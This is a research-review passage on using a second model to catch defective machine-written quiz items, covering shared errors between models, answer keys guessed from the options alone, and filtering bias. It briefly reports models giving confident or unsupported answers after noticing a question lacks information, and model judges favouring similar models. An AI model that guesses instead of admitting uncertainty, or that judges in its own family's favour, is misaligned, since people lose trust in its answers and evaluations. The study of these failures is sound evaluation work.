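In *When All Options Are Wrong*, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) gave models addition problems with two options, both wrong, and no "none of the above". A model passed if it objected, declined to choose, or gave the correct sum. Some runs included a hint that the answer might not be among the options, and others included an instruction to choose exactly one.

| Model | Right option present | Both wrong, no hint | Both wrong, with hint | Both wrong, told to choose |
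|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 9% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 7% | under 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 14% | 88% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 55% | 99% | 89% |

These failures probably have more to do with following instructions than with arithmetic. Qwen-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, passed 96.5% of the time before it was trained to follow instructions and only 8% of the time afterward. People have the same weakness to some extent. Of 50 adults who took a 30-question quiz, 14 failed to spot any of the three questions with no right answer.

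When a question has no other correct option, adding "none of the above" lets the student model follow the instruction to pick an option and still be right, but models don't always pick it. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from about 63% to 28.5% when that phrase replaced the right option. Training on such questions raised it to 57.7%.

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found a smaller drop of about 12 points across 18 open models, but they replaced one option at random. On a four-option test, that removes the right answer only about a quarter of the time. If accuracy on the other items didn't change, it must have fallen by nearly 50 points on the items that lost their right answer.

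Models that reasoned before answering often did better. On a set of harder tests, GPT-4o lost 3.9 points, and two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 2.0 and 2.5. But even with reasoning, Gemini Flash 2.0 lost 7.8 points and the untuned version of Qwen2.5 7B lost 14.6.

Models can be much less likely to reject all the options when those options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists of options and added "none of the above". Models picked "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random. When the other options were the item's own wrong options, models picked it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge test, and 7% to 37% of the time on a set of European human rights cases.

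When "none of the above" was not an option, the models' average confidence in their choices from the human rights lists was between 74% and 87%, although every choice was wrong. Some of these answers would probably pass a confidence threshold such as the 90% that Wei and colleagues used.

These experiments show how often the student fails to flag a question with no right option, but not how often it would match a teacher's faulty key. Even when the student doesn't flag the problem, the question still fails the check if the student picks a different wrong option from the teacher.

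### Missing information and newer reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often identify that a question is missing information but answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model's reasoning identifies missing or ambiguous information and how often a model that has identified it declines to answer.

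*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) has figures for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 404 unanswerable questions. Its reasoning explicitly identified the defect in nearly four fifths of them. In 42.7% of those cases, the final answer was nevertheless an unsupported one. On about a third of all the questions, then, the model wrote down what was wrong and gave an answer regardless. (A little further training cut the 42.7% to 4.5%.)

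A quiz maker who can read the student's reasoning should check it as well as the final answer. If the discount is missing from the shirt question, a student might write "the discount isn't given, so I'll assume 20%" and then give the answer in the key, $100. A program that compares only final answers would keep the question, but one that also searched the reasoning for mentions of missing information would flag it.

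*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards a model for responding to such a question by asking for the missing fact, giving an answer that depends on it, or declining to answer. A student might therefore answer the shirt question with a formula, $80 divided by one minus the discount. The comparison program should treat this as a warning about the question, not as a badly formatted answer.

Seven reasoning models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) declined unanswerable questions less reliably than people did. They also wrote at least as much reasoning on these questions as on answerable ones, so defective items take no less computing time to check.

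Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", a model can only gain by answering. The blind check needs a model that admits when it doesn't know, and a high score on ordinary tests doesn't show that a model will do this.

### Finding the key without the question

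If the options alone give away the key, a defect in the question won't stop the student from matching it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* describes a test for such items, using Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. The procedure is:

1. Hide the question and show a model only the four options.
2. Ask for the likeliest answer eight times, each time with the options in a random order.
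3. Reject the item if the model finds the key five or more times.

A model that guesses at random has a 2.7% chance of finding the key that often. Claude Haiku 4.5 found it all eight times on 1,419 items, and random guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one. The test removed about a third of the bank. GPT-5.6 still found about half of the remaining keys, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49%, GPT-5.4 found 35% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32%.

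Most of the other models did little better than their preferences for certain positions would predict. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29%, apparently above chance, but it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was the key slightly more often than any other letter. To separate such habits from use of the options' content, the researcher took 400 items and put the key in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its four accuracy rates must add up to 100%, however strongly it favours one position. GPT-5.6's rates added up to 201%.

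The strong models seem to have relied mainly on legal knowledge. In one item about what a child under 14 may do independently, two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first phrase comes from Ukrainian law. Always choosing the longest option would have scored just 28%.

This kind of knowledge gives some protection against wrong keys, because it leads the student towards the true statement rather than the option the teacher favoured. It doesn't protect against defective questions. If a teacher accidentally attached one of these sets of options to an incomplete question, GPT-5.6 might still match the key about half the time.

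Surface cues offer no protection in either case. Using their question-guessing method, Balepur and colleagues found such cues in 12% of MMLU items and 31% of items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with model-generated options.

Removing cues is harder than finding them. When the judicial study replaced wrong options with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 39% to 17%. This is well below chance, so the options still contained information about the key. Changing the format worked better. On Swiss law exams with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 23%, slightly below chance. When Balepur and colleagues had three models repair badly written TruthfulQA items, more than half of the rewritten items contained new writing errors.

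An options-only test is a useful addition to a blind check, but it misses cues that depend on the question's wording. The "Flibulation" cue works only if the student can see that the question uses the same word as one of the options, so a test that hides the question can't detect it.

### Which unanswerable items get through

The fifth option in *Shared Imagination* allows a rough estimate of how much it helps to give models a way to avoid answering. Models did not choose it on 41% of direct questions and 72% of passage questions. If they then matched the key as often as they had without the fifth option, about 22% of direct questions and 62% of passage questions would pass the check, down from 47% and 85%. For GPT-4 Turbo alone, the figures would be roughly 5% and 29%. The true rates could be higher, because the questions that models don't identify as fictional may also be the ones whose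 keys are easiest to guess.

A blind student is therefore good at catching unanswerable items that look odd or whose options are equally arbitrary, because it either declines them or answers them inconsistently. It tends to pass items that have a natural best guess. The shirt question without its discount can be either kind. A careful student will ask for the discount if it is given no options. If it is given the original four prices, a student determined to answer can work backwards from each one. Prices of $96, $104 and $120 would mean discounts of about 16.7%, about 23.1% and a third, while $100 would mean 20%, the most ordinary sale discount of the four. The student chooses $100 and matches the key, even though the question doesn't give enough information to answer it.

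## How often different models make the same mistake

In the worked example with 1,000 items, when the key was wrong and the student model also got the item wrong, its answer matched the key 60% of the time. That figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compares the wrong answers of several hundred models.

### When both models are wrong

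Kim and colleagues used model answers collected by two public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, covers open models, and most of its questions have ten options. Stanford's Helm also covers commercial models, and its questions have four options. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both had missed and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer.

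| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Wrong answers from different models on Hugging Face matched more than three times as often as they would if the models had chosen at random. Giving each quiz question ten options therefore protects against shared mistakes much less than a calculation based on random choice suggests.

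These rates apply only to questions that both models answer incorrectly. Across all questions, an average pair of models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of Helm questions and 17.7% of Hugging Face questions, according to figures Gorbett and colleagues quote from the same study.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how shared traits affect how often two models agree when both are wrong. On Hugging Face, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture. It was also higher for models of similar size. On Helm, where companies often don't disclose such details, they could estimate only the effect of a shared company, which was 2.2 points.

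Accuracy mattered more on Helm than on Hugging Face. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the Helm questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same change adds about five percentage points.

A more accurate student can still be the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes that could match the teacher's. In the worked example, the student with shared errors passed 30% of the wrong keys. A stronger student that gets a quarter of the wrong-key items wrong, and repeats the teacher's answer in 74% of those cases, would pass only 18.5%.

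Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. It made stronger models look less accurate, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the grading model had missed. A quiz maker who treats the match rate as the teacher's accuracy will likewise overrate a weak teacher when the student is strong and underrate a strong teacher when the student is weak.

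A few pairs of models answered almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly stated a connection between the models. Using one to check the other's questions would catch almost no wrong answer keys.

### A second measure, and a problem with both

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Their formula compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

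similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, the expected agreement is about 65%, which is the sum of 0.8 × 0.8 for questions both get right and 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 for questions where both choose the same wrong answer. If the models agree on 85% of questions, their similarity is 0.57, on a scale from 0 for no more agreement than their accuracy produces to 1 for complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

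Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This supports Kim and colleagues' result, though the studies overlap because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

When models judged free-text answers without a key, they also favoured models similar to themselves. All nine judges did this, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% against 41%.

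Wrong answer keys distort both measures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, the main test in the Hugging Face data. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so the shared answer was defensible.

Such extreme cases are rare. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about a quarter to 100%. But even a few wrong keys could make the link between accuracy and shared errors look stronger than it is. If 2% of keys are wrong and models answer those questions correctly, the models will all appear to make the same mistakes. These false errors would make up a twentieth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, and a fifth for a model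 that scores 90%.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Each Claude model missed 12 to 15 of the questions that GPT-4.1 also missed, and chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 50% to 71% of them. The models' preferences for certain answer letters would alone have produced matches on only 27% to 38%. The difference could be chance for Claude Opus 4.7, which shared the fewest missed questions with GPT-4.1.

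The models also made these mistakes consistently. Across the three comparisons, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in an average of 84% to 93% of attempts, and the Claude models in 70% to 87%, so repeating the questions would have exposed few of the shared errors. In Ding's main experiment, which tested OpenAI models, answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right in all twelve comparisons, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

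### The effective number of votes

If models share errors, a panel of them gives less information than its size suggests. A standard formula from survey statistics expresses this as an effective number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The result is the number of independent voters whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. It equals the number of models in the panel when φ is 0, and one when φ is 1.

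*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. A teacher and one student with that correlation would be worth 1.44 votes, so the student would add less than half a vote.

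All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these answers may be reasonable minority readings, because people disagree on many of the items. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation between their errors, to 0.456, and reduced the panel to 1.94 independent votes.

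Human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but the comparison favors people. The researcher simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from those that annotators had given an item. This removes any tendency of particular annotators to make the same mistakes. The researcher also used the most common of those labels as the right answer.

The formula has another limitation that matters when a quiz maker uses several models to answer the questions. It relies on correlations between pairs of models, which don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions, and each pair has exactly one miss in common. All three may have missed the first question, with each also missing a different one of the others. Or each pair may have missed a different question together, so that no question was missed by all three. The pairwise correlations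 are the same in both cases.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model gets the same question wrong. On 330 competition maths problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, and some of the 17 may have wrong answer keys.

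A method that chooses among the models' answers, such as the adjudication in *MathDuels*, cannot be right when every model is wrong. If that happens on 5.2% of problems, the method can be right on at most 94.8%. Shared errors are less of a problem for detecting wrong answer keys, because models that are all wrong may still give different answers. The four models that Liu studied all gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of problems from the same maths test.

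Question format also affects how often models fail on the same questions. Chen posed the same 79 graduate science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, there were ten questions that every model got wrong, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Options let models guess or eliminate answers, so in a large panel at least one model will usually be right. Removing the options makes models less likely to give the same wrong answer, but it also leaves more questions that the answering model can't answer.

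### Does a student from another family help?

A common precaution is to choose a student from a different family, meaning a different company or line of models. In every comparison below, errors were less correlated across families than within them, but the differences were mostly small.

| Study | Task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixture of tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
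| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Liu | Reasoning problems | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | True-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | True-or-false claims | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In the nine-model panel, the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

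Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different families did little to prevent shared errors, even where it reduced them most. They measured this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it treats a claim as true. With mass-mean probes, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With logistic probes, the rate was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

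This can happen because joint error depends on each model's own error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the individual error rates accounted for the rest. Some of the cross-family pairs also included less accurate models. When the researchers restricted the comparison to families with several models each, this difference in accuracy disappeared. Pairing models from different families then lowered joint acceptance by about one point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic probes. When the models also had to be similar in size, the one-point reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

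Individual pairs differed far more, with the share of false claims that both models accepted ranging from 0.5% to 29%. On average, disagreements exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors, and the other model shared the remaining 60% or so. That 60% is close to the worked example's assumption that the student misses half of the items with wrong keys, although judging a claim true or false is simpler than answering a quiz question.

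### Why the jury study looks more optimistic

Liu argues that agreement between models is useful because their errors are less correlated. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest, its most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. A panel of four models from different families, choosing among the same solutions, was right 56.7% of the time, the best result possible with those solutions.

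Panels of different models beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on the same contest, even when panel size and the average accuracy of the members were equal. Asking one model 32 times gave 43.3% accuracy, while asking four models once each gave 70%.

These results mostly concern using a second model instead of repeating the first, whereas Gorbett and colleagues compared different second models. In Liu's data, error correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for two models from the same family, and 0.47 for models from different families. About three quarters of the reduction therefore came from switching models, and the rest from choosing one from another family.

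How often wrong answers match also depends on the type of question. They rarely match on AIME problems, where even a few correct answers can win the vote, but they always match on true-or-false claims. Multiple-choice questions fall in between, and Liu's panel gained only two to three points on them.

Liu also used a different measure, counting how often the panel's preferred answer was right. That can improve a great deal without much change in how often every model makes the same mistake. For a quiz maker, only those shared mistakes determine which wrong answer keys pass the check.

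In Liu's study, the panel's most common answer was right on only 46% of MMLU-Pro questions, although Chen measured 85% for one panel member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a sample from the same test. Unfinished or misread answers could explain this gap. If they do, Liu's rates of shared error for the multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, may be unreliable, and the maths results are safer to rely on.

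Adding different models can lower accuracy if some are much weaker. Across 455 groups of three models, Chen found that a majority vote on MMLU-Pro was on average ten points less accurate than the group's best model alone. When the models were about equally accurate, a vote among three different models was 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best one. A quiz maker should therefore choose the most accurate model to answer the questions, make sure it isn't the model that wrote them, and treat using a different model family as a small bonus.

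### Why models share mistakes

Researchers have measured some possible causes of shared errors, but others are still conjecture. Of those measured, a common origin has the clearest link to shared errors. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes models that users made by further training an existing one, and Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture shared more errors. This is a correlation, but such models very likely inherit mistakes.

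Question difficulty seems to explain less of the overlap in models' mistakes than one might expect. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shared difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if its members' errors were independent, and at most about a third in other versions of the calculation. However, the researcher measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question that is easy for people may still mislead models.

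Models' preferences for certain option positions account for a measurable part of their agreement on wrong answers. In Ding's tests, both GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D less often than the other letters, and shuffling the options often changed which answer they preferred. Shuffling the options for the student should remove most of this agreement, so tests with a fixed order may slightly overstate how often models make the same mistake.

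Popular misconceptions are harder to quantify. Liu read the graduate science questions that all four models got wrong in the same way and found conventions that every model had applied, such as reporting a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use when the question required another. There were only about six such questions. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that misconceptions and misleading wording explain why switching to a different model family helps so little, but they did not test this.

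Shared training text is an obvious possible cause, but none of these studies compared models trained on deliberately different text. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that using Mamba, a design that processes text differently from most language models, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive. This makes shared data a more plausible cause than shared design.

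Models may also pick up errors by training on one another's outputs. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to rule this out, and the trend towards similar mistakes remained. But developers can also train on other companies' outputs, which this comparison doesn't rule out. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Developers can use text written by other models in that training, so the result is consistent with models picking up each other's errors but doesn't prove that they do.

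### When the teacher also writes the question

All these measurements use fixed questions or claims that neither model wrote for the other. In a machine-written quiz, the model that writes the questions also chooses the wording and the wrong options, and either can lead the answering model to the same mistake. For example, a model that wrongly adds 20% to undo a 20% discount might write, "What was the price before the 20% was taken off the $80?" That wording could lead the answering model to add 20% of $80, when the discount was 20% of the original price.

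The overlap could therefore be higher than the published figures. Gorbett and colleagues raise this possibility for models that check each other's text, but do not test it. The experiment with invented concepts also suggests it, since models matched about half of the keys to direct questions that had no factual answer. But some wrong keys are slips, such as recording B after correctly working out C, and the answering model is unlikely to repeat those.

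A quiz maker can measure the overlap for a particular pair of models by collecting questions for which the teacher wrote a wrong key and counting how often the student gives the same wrong answer. People have to find these questions by reading the teacher's raw output, because a collection drawn from questions the student flagged would leave out the shared errors. If the student reproduces 12 of 40 wrong keys, the estimated rate is 30%, with a plausible range of about 17% to 47%. That range is wide, but it rules out the 3.3% that independent errors would produce in the worked example.

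## Sound questions the check removes, and the bias this leaves in a test

The second model's answer can differ from the key because the question is defective or because the model isn't good enough to answer it. The model's errors are much more common on hard questions, so the check removes a disproportionate number of sound hard questions.

In the worked example with 1,000 generated items, the student answered 90% of the 850 sound items correctly, and the check removed the other 85. Suppose that 650 of the sound items are ordinary ones, which the student gets right 98% of the time, and 200 are hard ones, which it gets right 64% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but the check removes 72 of the hard items (36%) and only 13 of the ordinary ones (2%).

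### A filter tested on human-written problems

False rejections are hard to count among generated questions because nobody knows beforehand which ones are sound. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by running a filter on 500 human-written competition maths problems, nearly all of which should be sound. The filter used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small maths model, to judge whether each problem was solvable.

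| Difficulty level | Problems | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 15 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 66 | 49% |
| All | 500 | 151 | 30% |

The hardest problems made up 27% of the set before filtering and 19% afterwards.

This filter has a model judge whether each problem can be solved. It doesn't compare a blind answer with a key, so a blind check could do better or worse. The same model scores 83.6% on the larger test these problems come from, so a blind check by that model would have rejected about 16% of the problems, roughly half as many as the filter did. The model must have labelled some problems unsolvable that it could solve.

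Requiring more agreement also removes more questions. Seegmiller and colleagues generated 150,000 maths problems and had the same model solve each one three times. Requiring at least two of the three answers to match left 90,000 problems, and requiring all three to match left 45,000. These counts don't show how many of the removed problems were defective, but the stricter rule disproportionately removes difficult ones. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, it will get at least two of three attempts right 78% of the time, but all three right 34% of the time.

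### Hard items and wrong keys look alike

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, found that harder generated problems were less likely to be valid. One model wrote maths problems with solutions, and a smaller one tried each problem 16 times. The researchers measured difficulty by the solve rate, the share of attempts that matched the first model's answer, with a lower rate meaning a harder problem. They called a problem valid if a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached the same answer as the first model.

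Part of this relationship comes from how they measured it. A wrong key lowers the solve rate of even an easy question, because a student's correct answer won't match the key. Gemini's mistakes would also make some hard but sound problems look invalid. Still, a quiz maker who selects generated questions for a low solve rate will get wrong keys along with hard questions.

Havrilla and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated new questions by modifying the hardest existing ones. They suspect that their program kept choosing questions with faulty solutions, because their low solve rates made them look valuable, and that these led to more faulty questions. For the final set, they kept only questions with solve rates between 10% and 90%, which left about 80,000 of 320,000 on average. Most of the rest were removed because the student model had never solved them, and some of those were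 probably sound.

Whether a filter spares hard items can depend on the kind of item. *Proof2Hybrid* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a test from proofs in an online algebraic geometry textbook. Several models introduced errors into the proofs, and four other models each judged every altered proof three times. The researchers kept an altered proof if the models judged it wrong seven to ten times out of 12. A similar filter kept an original proof only if models judged it correct at least eight times out of 12.

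Peng and colleagues argue that the filter for original proofs keeps difficult ones, because a model that can't follow a proof finds no flaw in it and accepts it. The filter for altered proofs tends to remove those with the subtlest errors, because models are most likely to miss these errors and the filter drops any altered proof judged correct in at least half of the verdicts. Of up to ten altered versions of each proof, about two remained after filtering. Expert mathematicians later confirmed that more than 98.75% of the remaining versions were wrong, as intended.

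### How filtering changes scores

The check keeps only questions where the student's answer matched the key, so the student scores 100% on the finished test if it gives the same answers again. Other models also score higher if they tend to miss the same questions as the student.

Suppose a test has 100 sound items and the student answers 80 correctly. The check keeps those 80. The table shows how this changes the scores of four models.

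| Model | Items missed | Misses shared with the student | Score on all 100 | Score on the 80 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 20 | 20 | 80% | 100% |
| Similar model | 20 | 14 | 80% | 92.5% |
| Less similar model | 20 | 8 | 80% | 85% |
| Stronger, less similar model | 10 | 5 | 90% | 93.75% |

The first three models are equally accurate, but their scores now differ by up to 15 points. The strongest model now scores below the student, and its lead over the similar model shrinks from ten points to about one. A model whose errors were independent of the student's would miss four of the questions the student missed and still score 80%.

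Defective items that pass the check distort the scores further. In the worked example with shared errors, the check kept 822 items, of which 30 had wrong keys and 27 were unanswerable. A model that knew every correct answer would be marked wrong on the 30 and could only guess at the 27, so it would score between 93% and 96%. The student would score 100%, even though it gets one sound item in ten wrong.

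Test makers should therefore not rank the student on a test it filtered, and should be wary of the scores of closely related models. Peng and colleagues, however, ranked all four of their judges on the finished test. Among 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, up from third on an older maths test, while o3 fell from first to third, Qwen3-235B stayed fifth and DeepSeek-R1 fell from sixth to eighth. The judges therefore gained no visible advantage as a group. The upper limit of ten verdicts may have helped prevent one, because it removed altered proofs that the judges nearly always saw through.

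*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checked directly for this kind of advantage and found none. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model used in both the filtering and the final comparison. It scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. This is weak evidence, because Opus could be the better model, and Sonnet might have scored even lower without the filter.

A filter that removes the items a model gets right can instead put similar models at a disadvantage. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* removed legal questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. Models whose choices had been similar to Haiku's tended to lose more from this selection, but the pattern rests on twelve data points and depends heavily on one.

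The choice of questions matters most when models are nearly tied. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites a comparison of models descended from Llama and Qwen. In five of six tests, more than a third of the questions worked very differently for the two families, even among models with equal total scores. On two of the tests, selecting questions by features that predicted which family they favoured turned a near-tie into a lead of six to eleven points for either family. A student from one family could accidentally produce a similar imbalance.

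Removing items doesn't always affect a ranking. If every model misses an item, deleting it raises all the scores without changing their order. Nananukul and Kejriwal left out all 125 medical questions they considered ambiguous, and their twelve models stayed in the same order. But removing items that one model misses and others get right can change the ranking.

### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

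A model also has an advantage on a test it wrote. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests and take one another's. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models on the same test, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written test. On average, the ratio was 0.10 higher on a model's own maths test and 0.06 higher on its own language test. A model of average ability would therefore look about 10% better than average on maths questions it had written.

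Wrong keys were the main cause. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key will often repeat it when it takes the test, and gets a point for doing so. Yuan and colleagues isolated this effect by having models write keys for human-written questions. It accounted for about 67% of the bias in maths and 80% in language. The rest came from models writing about subjects they are good at and wording questions in a style familiar to them. (These shares are approximate, because the three effects add up to more than the total bias.)

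A second model can catch some of these wrong keys. In the worked example with shared errors, the blind check reduces their share from 10% of items to 3.6%, which should remove more than half of this part of the teacher's advantage.

In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues that most resembles this check, each teacher model saw the other models' answers and reasoning and could then revise its keys. This reduced the bias by 8% in maths, 27% in language and 7% in everyday reasoning. But this method keeps every item and leaves the final decision to the teacher, whereas a filter would remove the items on which the models disagree. Combining tests written by several models, together with other repairs, worked much better and reduced the bias to about 0.02 or less.

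Some of the teacher's advantage does not come from the answer key. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation into English from languages such as Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, and all three translated them. When each model judged the translations of its own texts, it ranked itself first on average, 0.26 to 0.55 places higher than the other two models ranked it. When an independent scoring program judged the translations, the models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on texts they had written.

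According to Xu and colleagues, each model translated its own texts better than the other models did because those texts were repetitive and in its own style. The effect may be weaker in widely used languages, where models write more varied texts. A blind check can't remove this kind of bias, because the items may be sound.

A second-model filter can reduce the advantage the teacher gets from wrong keys, but it gives the student a new advantage. If the second model is similar to the teacher, the filter may also preserve or increase the teacher's advantage, because it will pass wrong keys that both models agree on and remove hard questions that the teacher would probably miss if it answered them again.

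### Separating hard items from wrong ones

A quiz maker who wants to keep the hard questions needs more evidence than one answer that differs from the key, and collecting several answers to the same question can help. Vendrow and colleagues expected models to disagree with the key when it was wrong, but with one another when the question was badly written.

*Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral used this kind of evidence to filter maths problems for its first reasoning model. A model attempted each problem 16 times, and the developers removed the problem if most of its answers agreed with one another but not with the key. They had already removed problems that the model never solved, including hard ones with scattered wrong answers that this rule would have kept. Together, the difficulty and correctness filters cut 501,000 problems to 38,000, though some of those removed were too easy.

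Such patterns are only a rough guide. Among the questions that every model missed in Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical audit, the model reviewers faulted 63% of those on which most models chose the same answer, different from the key's, and six of the other 13 (46%). Deleting every question with such agreement would have removed 35 apparently sound ones. Scattered answers don't prove that a question is sound either, because it may be ambiguous or unanswerable.

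A strong model should usually do better than a weak one on hard questions, so a question on which it does worse may have a wrong but tempting key. Reflection AI removed such questions from its maths and science data, according to *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026). For web-search questions, it required the strong model's solve rate to be at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, unless the weak model never solved the question. Taken literally, that exception keeps questions that neither model can solve, so other filters have to catch the ones with wrong keys.

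This method can also remove sound questions by chance. Suppose the strong model solves a question 60% of the time and the weak model 40% of the time. With four attempts each, the weak model will do better 17% of the time, and with sixteen, about 9% of the time. Reducing these false rejections requires many more answers.

Reflection AI also had a model diagnose failures on questions adapted from science forums by reviewing the question, the key and several graded attempts together. If several attempts agreed on another answer, the key was probably wrong. If a rejected answer made sense under another reading, the question was ambiguous. Otherwise, the grader might have treated equivalent answers differently, or the question might be hard. This takes several attempts and an extra review for each question, but it can save questions that need only a small repair. For example, a student that answers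 3.51 m/s may be marked wrong when the key is 3.5 m/s, which can be fixed by specifying the precision in the question.

A stronger student rejects fewer sound questions. Mistral's developers first filtered their problems with Mistral Large 2, trained a better solver on those that remained, and then used that solver to recheck the whole original set. They believed that the weaker model alone would have discarded many hard but valid problems. In the worked example, raising the student's accuracy to 95% halved the number of sound items lost. The drawbacks are that a second pass takes more computation and that the best available model is often one that test makers want to rank.

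When a question comes from a passage, a student that misses it can try again with the passage in view. If it then answers correctly, the question was probably hard only because the student lacked the information. Testa and colleagues took a second failure as a sign that the question was ambiguous, badly worded or not supported by the text.

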